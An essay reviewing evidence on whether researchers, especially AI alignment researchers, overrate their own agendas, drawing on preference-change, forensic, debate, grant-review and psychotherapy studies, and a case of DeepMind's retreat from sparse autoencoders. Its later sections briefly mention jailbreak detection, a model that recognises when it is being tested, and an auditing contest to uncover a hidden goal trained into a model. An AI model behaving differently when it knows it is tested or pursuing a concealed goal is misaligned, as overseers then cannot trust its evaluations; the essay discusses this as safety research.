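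Alós-Ferrer and colleagues took two equally rated items and paired each with a different item, instead of asking people to choose between the two. They paired one with something better, so that people would probably reject it, and the other with something worse, so that people would probably choose it. When someone made an unexpected choice, the researchers discarded the items involved, which Izuma and Murayama argue reintroduced some of the artefact. An analysis that kept every item still found an effect but couldn't measure its size, because it counted some rejected items as chosen.

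Not every study has found an effect. Holden's *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* (2013) had participants explicitly compare the items with each other and found no sign that choosing had changed their preferences.

### How large the effect is

Izuma and Murayama combined the four corrected results they could use and found a small effect, less than half the size in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants between them. Their estimate lies between the other two:

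| | Studies | Effect size (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analysis, uncorrected | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Izuma and Murayama, corrected | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Enisman and colleagues, corrected | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

The studies in Enisman's analysis averaged only about 51 participants. Small studies can exaggerate an effect if those that find little or no effect go unpublished, but Enisman and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. The result also held up under several methods of analysis. It seems safe to conclude that choosing changes ratings, at least in the laboratory.

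The effect size *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.40 and the results are bell-shaped, a random person who had made a choice would show a larger spread than a random person from the comparison group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if choosing had no effect. A difference of this size is almost impossible to see in one person, though it is easy to detect in a sample of 2,000.

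To estimate roughly how much choosing could add to an own-agenda gap, suppose a researcher rates ten agendas on a five-point scale, and that spreads have a standard deviation of one point. Choosing one agenda over a close rival would then add 0.4 points to the spread between them. If half of this is a rise in the chosen agenda and half is a fall in the rival, her own agenda gains 0.2 points and the average of the other nine falls by about 0.02, so her gap grows by 0.22 points. If she gives her own agenda 5 and the others 3.5 on average, the choice would account for about a seventh of her gap. The standard deviation is a guess, but it would have to be several times larger for a single choice to explain most of a gap that size.

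### Whether people are justifying the choice

Even if choosing something does make people rate it higher, the cause needn't be motivated reasoning. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, suggest that much of the change could happen while people are still deciding. In their example, someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally, mainly for taste. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't settle it, so she thinks about health and picks the orange. She still has health in mind when she rates them again, so she rates the orange higher because she has considered more information, and she needn't be defending her choice.

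Lee and Pezzulo tested models of this process against data from 457 people who had rated and chosen snacks. They aimed to show that weighing evidence during a decision can produce a spread, and their work doesn't establish that it usually does. They also cite an earlier analysis in which people's second ratings contained more information relevant to their choices than their first ratings did. If the spread were only random error, the order of the ratings shouldn't matter.

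This explanation fits agendas well. A student with offers to work on debate and on another agenda may ask for the first time which would still work on a much more capable model. If the answer favours debate, she should rate it higher. An outsider who saw her rating rise around the time she chose might call it rationalisation, even though it rose because she had learned something.

The control group that rates twice before choosing can't separate the effect of comparing the items from that of justifying the choice, because its members haven't yet compared the items when they rate them again. Sharot's blind choices can, because participants saw only nonsense strings and had nothing to compare. But they might still have inferred that they had some reason for their choice, as Bem's theory would suggest, without feeling any need to defend it.

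Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether choosing something makes people like it more when the choice teaches them nothing and real money is at stake. Some participants saw a target lottery, such as a 25% chance of £12 and otherwise £2, next to one with the same payoffs but only a 20% chance of £12. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the target. Other participants saw the target next to a slightly better lottery and would reject it. The experimenters could therefore decide at random who chose the target, without deceiving anyone. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

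Alós-Ferrer and Granic did this with eight target lotteries and analysed the choices of 586 people. On average, people who had earlier chosen the target lotteries picked them 6.05 times out of eight, those who had earlier rejected them 6.02 times, and a separate group that had never seen them 6.06 times. They had planned the study to be large enough to detect an effect half the size of Enisman's.

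This is good evidence that merely picking something doesn't make people want it more. It is much weaker evidence about dissonance, since someone who takes the obviously better lottery has nothing to regret. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge this and leave open whether choices with real drawbacks on each side would change preferences. They measured choices that could cost people money, while most of the other experiments asked for ratings. A researcher's survey answer is more like a rating, though her decision to turn down a rival job offer is closer to a lottery choice.

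### The multi-laboratory test of dissonance

In the best-known test of dissonance outside the free-choice experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Experimenters remind some of them that they are free to refuse and instruct the others to write it. Students who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the essay's position.

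Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and included 3,822 in the main analysis. The reminder made students feel much freer to decline (6.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4) but made no difference to their attitudes (effect size −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04). The study they replicated had reported an effect of 2.40, with ten people in each condition.

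Students who wrote an essay against their own view ended up more favourable to the position they argued for than students who wrote a neutral essay, by 0.26 standard deviations. So arguing for a position seems to change people's minds a little, whether or not they feel free to refuse. The students might have been reducing dissonance, or they might have thought of some good arguments for the position.

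Critics replied that students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this is possible, but they found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups had felt freer still. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued against their own view, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues respond that this correlation might arise because people with strong opinions both feel less free to write such an essay and are harder to persuade. They don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment.

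The replication weakens the prediction that researchers who freely chose their agenda will become more attached to it than those whose supervisor assigned it. Both groups spend years writing papers and grant applications in favour of their agenda. If arguing for something is what changes people's minds, it could affect both groups equally. The replication doesn't undermine Enisman's estimate, which comes from different experiments.

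### From posters to careers

Some features of a career choice should strengthen the effect. Chen and Risen found a larger effect when they made the choice matter more to participants, though their evidence was borderline. According to Lee and Pezzulo, the spread is also larger when two options seem about equally good, when people are unsure how good they are, and when each is better in a different respect. A student deciding between debate and interpretability may face all three conditions. If she had always thought debate was far better, the choice would be easy and we would expect her rating to change little. But larger changes after hard choices wouldn't by themselves show that choosing had changed anyone's opinion, because the artefact is also largest then.

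Most psychological studies of real careers predate the discovery of the artefact. Izuma and Murayama list two studies of job choice, from 1966 and 1975, among the results most vulnerable to Chen and Risen's critique. They are more positive about part of a study by Lyubomirsky and Ross, which followed high-school students applying to college. The students lowered their opinion of colleges that rejected them. The colleges made that choice, so the students' hidden preferences can't have produced the result. If researchers react the same way, someone who failed to get an interpretability job could come to think less of interpretability, and her own-agenda gap would grow even though she hadn't chosen anything.

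There is also some evidence that high stakes don't reliably produce justification. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the multi-laboratory test, brings together studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies. Fraternities with harsher initiations were not more united, and cults tended not to survive when their prophecies failed. Cult members are a better comparison for alignment researchers than conscripts, who didn't choose to serve. Many cult members have sacrificed a great deal for a belief about the future, and many seem to abandon that belief when it proves false. But a failed prophecy is much clearer evidence against a belief than anything an alignment agenda is likely to face.

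Expertise could weaken the effect. People who know the options well should be more certain of their value, so choosing one should change their ratings less. Researchers also have colleagues who disagree with them and reviewers who look for mistakes, whereas participants rating posters in an experiment face no such criticism. How much the criticism helps depends on whether it comes from people working on other agendas or from close colleagues.

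These experiments also measure only how much people like something. Someone can like a poster without thinking it is the best one for everybody, so her rating is more like a personal rating than a field rating. A debate researcher could grow fonder of debate after choosing it without changing her mind about how much it would reduce risk. We therefore can't infer from these results how much choosing affects judgments that could be true or false.

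Finally, a participant chooses once and rates the items again within the hour, while a researcher renews her choice with every grant application and every new student. If each renewal raised her rating a little, a small effect could become large over ten years. But the effect could also fade between choices, or stop growing once she is thoroughly convinced. The only long-term evidence here is Sharot's three-year study, which followed a single choice of holiday destination and had a doubtful control.

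## What happens when experts are given a side or judge their own field?

In the corrected free-choice experiments, choosing had a modest effect (d = 0.40), but participants were mostly comparing things like snacks and posters, and their careers didn't depend on the answer. Experts at work are a better comparison for alignment researchers, but experts usually pick their own side. A psychologist who mostly testifies for prosecutors may have thought offenders were dangerous before any prosecutor contacted her, and a neuroscientist who wants more money for neuroscience probably thought the field was important when she began studying it.

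An experimenter can get round this by tossing a coin. If the coin decides which psychologists work for the prosecution, those who already think offenders dangerous are equally likely to land on either side, so two large groups will start with the same beliefs on average. If they later disagree by more than chance would produce, having a side must have caused it. People who didn't choose their side can't have chosen it for their beliefs. They have no choice to justify either, which also rules out dissonance about a past decision. What remains is whatever comes with being on a side, such as wanting it to win or spending more time on its arguments. (The same reasoning would apply to alignment trainees if a programme assigned them to agendas by lottery.)

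### Forensic experts and the side that pays

When an American court has to decide how dangerous a sex offender is, the prosecution and the defence may each bring an expert. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the lawyers look for experts likely to support them. This selection alone could explain why the two sides' experts disagree in real cases.

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to remove this selection. They recruited practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering free training. Weeks later the experts returned for what they thought was ordinary paid consulting and met a real attorney. They all scored the same four offender files for risk, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

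The study paid 108 experts. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. At the largest difference, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

The effect was larger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the instrument that left more to the expert's judgment. Evaluators using it have to decide, for example, whether somebody is glib or superficially charming. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher on its 40-point scale than defence experts did in all three main cases. Murrie's team also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate the usual contest in court.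 The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs.

The other instrument, the Static-99R, is more structured, and the two sides' scores on it differed significantly in only one of the four cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). But experts still use judgment when they decide how to present a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators whose reporting practices differed by side. Nobody assigned those evaluators to a side at random, so lawyers may have hired the ones whose habits suited them.

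Alignment researchers have no manual for scoring how much risk an agenda would remove. Their ratings are more like judgments of superficial charm than Static-99R scores, so we would expect being given a side to affect them more. But the forensic experts had a client who obviously wanted a particular answer, and a researcher filling in an anonymous survey has no client. The experiment also doesn't establish why the scores moved. The experts may have felt loyal to the attorney, hoped for more work, or read the files with one side's case in mind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias, so we can't assume it in a particular person.

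### Debaters who argue whichever side they draw

Competitive debaters are useful to study because tournaments already assign them to sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments at four international tournaments, with 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 motions. A typical debater had been competing for more than two years. In each round, debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then argued for about an hour.

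Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed them just before and just after each debate. They used three measures:

- *Factual beliefs.* Debaters gave the probability that a statement helpful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.
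- *Confidence.* They gave the probability that teams on one side of the motion would win most of the other debates taking place at the same time.
- *Donations.* They divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion.

For the first two, accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. The table shows how far apart the two sides were:

| | Gap before the debate | In standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
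|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence | 5.9 points | 0.23 | 7.9 points |
| Donations | 0.10 steps | 0.05 | 0.20 steps |

Fifteen minutes of preparation therefore separated the two sides' beliefs by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in donations was statistically significant after the debate but not before it. About half of the apparent rise in confidence is an artefact, because the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online tournaments, where the confidence gap was already 6.9 points beforehand. The remaining rise of about one point could easily be chance.

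Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably bring the debaters' views closer together, even though they had listened. At the online tournaments, they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after debating, up from 2.8. When Schwardmann's team repeated the factual questions at the end of those tournaments, the gap between the two sides' answers was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. Nobody followed the debaters after that.

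At the online tournaments, the researchers also varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize left the gap in factual beliefs almost unchanged (8.1 points, compared with 7.5 for the smaller prize). The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. This is a weaker test of incentives than a tenfold increase suggests, because even with €50 at stake, debaters lost only about €2 on average compared with neutral adjudicators. The result could therefore still be consistent with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people are more realistic when their mistakes have larger consequences.

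Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the rest, but their gap in confidence was no smaller. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs. So the bias persists among debaters even though the experts in their community know about it.

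Of the three measures, confidence is the closest to a field rating. It excludes the debater's own debate, so it measures how strong she thinks the case is when other people argue it. An alignment researcher who has to defend interpretability in a grant application is in a similar position, though she may defend it for years rather than an afternoon. But she also has time to do research and can change her mind without losing a round, while the debaters had every reason to concentrate on winning. The effect was also only about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies, which is a reason not to apply laboratory figures for bias directly to a profession.

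The debaters may have favoured their own side without any wish to believe in it. Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the gap arose because debaters thought up more arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this. Someone who has found four arguments for a motion and two against may conclude that the motion is strong, forgetting that she spent most of her time looking for arguments in favour. An interpretability researcher who has read hundreds of papers on interpretability and perhaps a dozen on control knows more good arguments for interpretability, and could make the same mistake without any wish to think well of her career.

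Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing for their position. Before the debates, left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by 4.6 points in their factual beliefs, in the direction their politics would suggest. Afterwards, when many had just argued against their own political leanings, the difference was only 1.4 points. If they are right, researchers who regularly have to argue for their agenda should keep a larger gap than colleagues who do the same work but leave the advocacy to someone else.

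### Scientists who judge work close to their own

Alignment researchers chose their agendas, so they are more like scientists who review grant applications in their own field than experts who are randomly assigned a side. A neurotoxicologist who supports a neurotoxicology project may be favouring her field. She may also have noticed that the project is unusually good, which reviewers from other fields would miss.

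Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separated these two possibilities at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Her idea was that favour raises the chances of every nearby application, good or bad, whereas better information helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. The table uses invented chances of funding to show the difference:

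| Application | Distant reviewer | Close reviewer, better informed | Close reviewer, biased | Close reviewer, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15% | 10% | 17% | 12% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Strong | 25% | 30% | 27% | 32% |

In this example, a weak applicant does worse with a close reviewer who is biased in his favour than with a distant one, because the close reviewer can see how weak the application is.

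To estimate the real figures, Li needed to know how good each application was, including the rejected ones. Applicants for the NIH's main research grant usually have publishable results before they apply. She therefore counted citations to papers that the applicant published on the proposed topic within about a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them (described in an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li 2013).

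Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so closeness could reflect quality. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four years, and temporary members, who are similar as scientists but have less influence. She therefore compared applicants whom the same number of committee members had cited, but different numbers of permanent members.

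Li's draft covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. One more permanent committee member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Favour unrelated to quality accounted for about 0.5 points, roughly what an applicant would gain by improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also over 50% more responsive to quality when an applicant was close to a permanent member. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants like any others, the research they funded would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications.

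The net benefit is small, and Li claims in the published abstract only that expertise "weakly" outweighs bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a similar figure, a loss in quality of around 3% if the NIH excluded closely linked reviewers. It also reports Li's concern that favouring familiar work could deter newcomers from entering a field.

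What Li calls bias could come from either self-selection or motivated reasoning. She points out that reviewers chose their areas and then invested heavily in them, through graduate study and setting up laboratories. The draft quotes a reviewer's view that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". He may have gone into neurotoxicology because he believed that, or come to believe it over a career there. He would vote the same way in either case, so Li's estimate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

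Li's method also needs an outcome that reviewers can't control, and citations only partly provide one. If a whole scientific community overrates a subject, its members will both fund and cite work on it, so their funding decisions will look like good judgment. Li acknowledges that this would lead her to underestimate bias. Alignment funders would have the same problem with citations, and they have no later measure of how much risk a project removed.

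The distinction still helps a funder decide what to ask specialists. If interpretability researchers overrate every interpretability project by about the same amount, their ranking of those projects won't change, and the funder can benefit from their knowledge. But the same bias could badly distort funding if they also decide how much money interpretability gets compared with control. An own-agenda gap compares agendas, so it is open to this kind of error.

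#### Why closer experts can also be harsher

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that specialists gave lower scores to work near their own. They ran a real competition for research ideas on endocrine-related disease at an American medical school. Each of 142 accomplished researchers scored 15 proposals randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring. The team measured how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own work by comparing the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical research.

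Evaluators whose own work was furthest from a proposal scored it about 0.9 points out of 10 higher than those whose work was closest, after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. The team thinks this is because specialists notice problems that other people miss. It found little sign that evaluators were instead marking down their competitors. Harshness increased steadily with closeness instead of jumping for the very nearest work, was similar for junior and senior evaluators, and was no greater for proposals that were both close and novel, which might have been the most threatening.

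Boudreau's team had no later measure of quality to show whether the harsher scores were more accurate. *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) suggests that stricter evaluators can also be better judges. It studied Italy's system for qualifying professors, which picks committee members at random from volunteers. Replacing an average member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger lowered a candidate's chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from 37%. Candidates who passed under stronger committees later earned more citations than those who passed under weaker ones, and candidates whom stronger committees rejected earned fewer than those rejected by weaker ones. If the stronger committees had only set a higher bar, the candidates they rejected should have earned more citations too. However, the study measured how accomplished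 the evaluators were, not how close their work was to a candidate's subject.

Li's result and Boudreau's are compatible because a specialist's score reflects both what she knows and what she favours. If her knowledge of the subject reveals flaws that lower her score by 1.5 points and her liking for it adds 0.5, she will score the work a point lower than an outsider would, despite her bias in its favour. The setting can change which effect is larger. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee, so a reviewer whose work was close to an applicant's could speak up for someone she respected. Boudreau's evaluators worked alone on anonymous proposals.

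The two studies also measured different kinds of closeness. Li's reviewers had used the applicant's work in their own papers, so they had presumably found it valuable. Boudreau's evaluators merely worked on similar topics. (Boudreau and colleagues, comparing the studies, describe Li's measure the wrong way round, as applicants citing reviewers.)

Neither study asked reviewers to rate a whole field. An interpretability researcher could find faults in most interpretability papers and still think interpretability is the most important agenda in alignment, so her harshness towards those papers isn't good evidence that she is impartial about the agenda. But if those faults do lower her rating of the field, she may rate it lower than outsiders do if they have seen only its best results, and her own-agenda gap will shrink or even turn negative.

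Boudreau's evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. The team measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. It thinks people misjudge ideas outside the established way of working, though it couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If alignment researchers react the same way, people working on unusual agendas will rate them much higher than their colleagues do, and part of the difference could come from colleagues underrating them.

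### Psychotherapists and the treatments they favour

Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades over a question closely resembling the one about agendas. Many have an *allegiance*, a preference for one kind of therapy, and trials tend to favour the therapy their researchers prefer. *Allegiance revisited* (Winter, 2010) cites a well-known 1999 paper by Luborsky and colleagues, in which allegiance explained 69% of the variance in the outcomes of comparative studies. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83, which would be extraordinarily high.

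Other estimates are lower. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research* describes Munder and colleagues' overview of 30 meta-analyses, which found a moderate but fairly robust link. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences*, a separate meta-analysis by Munder and colleagues (2012), put the share of variance at 12%, or a correlation of about 0.35.

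But even a correlation of 0.83 wouldn't show that allegiance biases trials. Leykin and DeRubeis (2009), in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, argued that the association should be distinguished from bias. Researchers may favour a therapy because they have seen it work, in which case their next trial will probably favour it too, and the result will be correct. Berman and Reich (2010), in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, likewise distinguished a possible source of error from a proven cause.

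Winter notes that apparent differences between therapies can almost disappear after adjusting for researchers' allegiance to a therapy. This adjustment removes an error if allegiance distorts the trials, but it removes a real difference if one therapy is better and most of the people testing it have noticed. Subtracting the average own-agenda gap from every alignment researcher's rating would carry the same risk.

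The 2012 meta-analysis tested the two explanations against each other by examining a case in which allegiance should have predicted nothing if researchers were simply backing better treatments. It still found the 12%, and Munder's team concluded that allegiance should count as a cause of the results.

Munder and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, analysed 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The link between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its outcome was stronger in trials with weaker methods. This supports bias as the explanation, because if supporters of a therapy were right about it, careful trials should show its superiority at least as clearly as careless ones. Differences in the conceptual quality of the treatments also accounted for part of the link, which suggests that researchers sometimes tested a well-designed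 version of their own therapy against a poor version of the rival.

Other evidence is more mixed. The dissertation *Allegiance Association or Bias?* examined 19 matched pairs of trials. Bias seemed to explain the results of ten pairs, including five of the seven closest matches, while real differences between the treatments best explained a minority. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) reports on a trial of three treatments for binge eating disorder, run at several sites by investigators with different allegiances. The relative success of the treatments didn't vary by site, so researchers with strong preferences can apparently run a trial without distorting its results.

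Overall, the evidence favours some bias on top of some justified preference. The size of the bias is hard to estimate, partly because researchers' skills also affect their results. A team that has spent years on cognitive therapy may deliver it unusually well and a rival therapy only adequately. Its trial would then correctly measure what that team can achieve with each therapy, but overstate the advantage of cognitive therapy for everyone else. Someone who relied on the trial would mistake the team's comparative advantage for a fact about the field.

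Alignment researchers could easily make this mistake, because a researcher who compares her method with a rival often has to build both. She knows how to get the best from hers and may settle for a rough version of the other. When hers wins, a real experimental result supports her high opinion of it, and she may not notice how much her preference contributed to that result. Supporters of the rival method could prevent this by preparing their own version, much as investigators with different allegiances shared the binge eating trial.

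## Do alignment researchers drop an agenda when results disappoint?

Interpretability researchers publicly compared a method that many of them had spent much of 2024 developing with a far simpler one, and the simpler one performed better. If strong motivated reasoning explains why researchers rate their own agendas highly, we would expect them to keep those ratings after bad results like this. If self-selection is the whole explanation, we would expect them to lower their ratings and leave once another agenda looks better.

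### What researchers hoped for from sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, each from one artificial neuron. Researchers first hoped each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them with combinations of neurons. In an example from *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

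A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the concepts from the combinations. It learns a long dictionary of patterns, and rebuilds any list of activations *x* by adding up a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern, each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. "Sparse" means that nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers don't specify which patterns the autoencoder should learn. They train it to rebuild the activations accurately from few patterns, and hope each pattern will match a concept people can recognise.

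In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had found millions of these patterns in one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could change the model's answers by strengthening or weakening a pattern. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that this raised the prospect of AI that was much easier to understand and control, although Anthropic's researchers didn't know how many patterns there were or how to tell whether they had found them all.

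### How Google DeepMind's team changed its mind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up autoencoders because they might make any activation readable, which would make much of its other work easier. The team spent much of 2024 on them. It judged its progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a given number of patterns, and it designed versions that scored better. But the team now says it learned little about its main question in the first six months after the Anthropic paper that prompted the work. A perfect score would have been very useful but wasn't realistic, and nobody knew what a smaller improvement in the score meant.

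An autoencoder can score well with the wrong dictionary. Suppose most of the cars in its training data are red. It can save an entry by storing "red car" as one pattern, which rebuilds red cars accurately but is no use for finding out whether the model represents something as red. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how badly the score can mislead, using artificial data in which the researchers knew the true concepts. Three of four leading designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the concepts. The team's scores could therefore have improved all year without the autoencoders getting much closer to the model's real concepts, if it has any. (The team came to doubt that as well.)

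The team learned more once it gave autoencoders a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team described trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those with a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get round the model's refusals. They compared two kinds of detector. One was a *linear probe*, a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples which mixture of activations goes with a harmful request. The other could use only a few of an autoencoder's patterns. They thought this restriction might help, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental features of the examples, and so cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

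The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data. A detector that used a single autoencoder pattern couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 patterns worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse than the probe on new ones.

When the first results disappointed the team, it suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too few real conversations, so it trained them on more. A researcher protecting a favourite method would look for an explanation like this, but so would one who wanted a fair test. The extra training closed about half of the gap, so the suspicion was partly right, but the team reported that the autoencoders still performed worse.

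Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the DeepMind project, likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoders didn't consistently beat simple methods at this kind of detection. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". At first they kept getting promising results, but the advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong rival method. Despite their preference, they kept testing and publicly revised the more favourable results they had posted a few months earlier.

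Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening but didn't think it was enough to change course. But other groups had also got poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them unlearn something. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They made the research a lower priority and suggested that the field had probably over-invested in it.

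By December 2025, one of the team's predictions had also failed. In 2024 it would have expected autoencoders to make it easier to stop a model from recognising tests. But when Anthropic suppressed this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best method used a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Google DeepMind says it would have struggled to reach the same conclusion with any confidence without practical tasks like these. It calls them *proxy tasks* because they stand in for a goal that nobody can test yet. It considers a proxy task good if success would make the researcher believe that she had come closer to the goal. The team also now tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and recommends discussing this with somebody outside the project. These habits make sense whether the danger is wishful thinking or honest error, since the reconstruction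 score was vague enough to allow both.

The team didn't abandon autoencoders altogether. Nanda says they do worse than simple methods when a researcher already knows which concept she wants to detect or change, but are "pretty great" at suggesting explanations she hadn't thought of. In the test on harmful requests, autoencoders even helped the probes that outperformed them. They revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, and the team removed these differences before training the probes.

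The best-known success came in a contest in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with autoencoders won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. But the contestants also had data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, and the DeepMind team thinks some solutions amounted to a fancy search through those documents.

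### Two readings of the change

The case is hard to reconcile with a strong form of motivated reasoning, in which researchers always protect their past choices. The team had worked on autoencoders for much of a year, and many other researchers were working on them partly because groups like this one did. Yet the team ran tests that its method could fail, published the failures and told the field that it was putting too much into the method.

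Pure self-selection fits better. Nanda says he always thought there was a good chance that the ambitious version of interpretability would fail, and someone with a moderate prior should change their mind after several bad results. The team's slowness is harder to interpret. It had hardly any news about autoencoders in early 2024, so it wasn't dismissing bad news. It may have picked an uninformative measure by mistake, as it believes, or it may have put off a discouraging test, as Caplin and Leahy's agents do, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

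A milder bias could also have survived the change. The team may have protected its belief that its own work is valuable, as a participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post suggested researchers do. It lowered its ratings of autoencoders and complete reverse-engineering but gives its new approach a high field rating.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. This change need not have lowered his estimate of the agenda's expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that an incredibly big deal is worth 100 and a medium one is worth 10. Moving from a 5% chance of the first to a 60% chance of the second then raises the expected value from 5 to 6. Nanda also didn't want anyone to conclude from his change of mind that the field should shrink. If he had rated interpretability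 in surveys before and after, his rating might not have fallen at all.

Comparative advantage can explain why the DeepMind team moved where it did, since it could drop its old goal and still use its expertise. But the case is a weak test of motivated reasoning, because the team lost little by admitting that it had been wrong. Its members kept their jobs and could cite much of their expertise as a reason for the new programme. A debate researcher whose skills, grant and reputation all depended on debate would lose far more by a similar admission, and the DeepMind case doesn't show that she would make it.

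### Too far or too late

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks the retreat has gone too far. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that alignment methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and that methods people understand are more likely to carry over to very different future systems. He compares much current work to fixing broken software by switching settings until the problem goes away.

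Gao also argues that the ambitious programme does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace parts of a model with their explanation of those parts and check whether the model still performs as well. On the strictest of these tests, every existing technique scores exactly zero. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for improvement, and proposes using weaker tests in the meantime. Google DeepMind's team would rather judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks. Each side therefore prefers a standard by which its own programme looks promising, as Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model would predict. Because the two sides disagree about whether the strict tests matter, a score of zero won't settle their argument.

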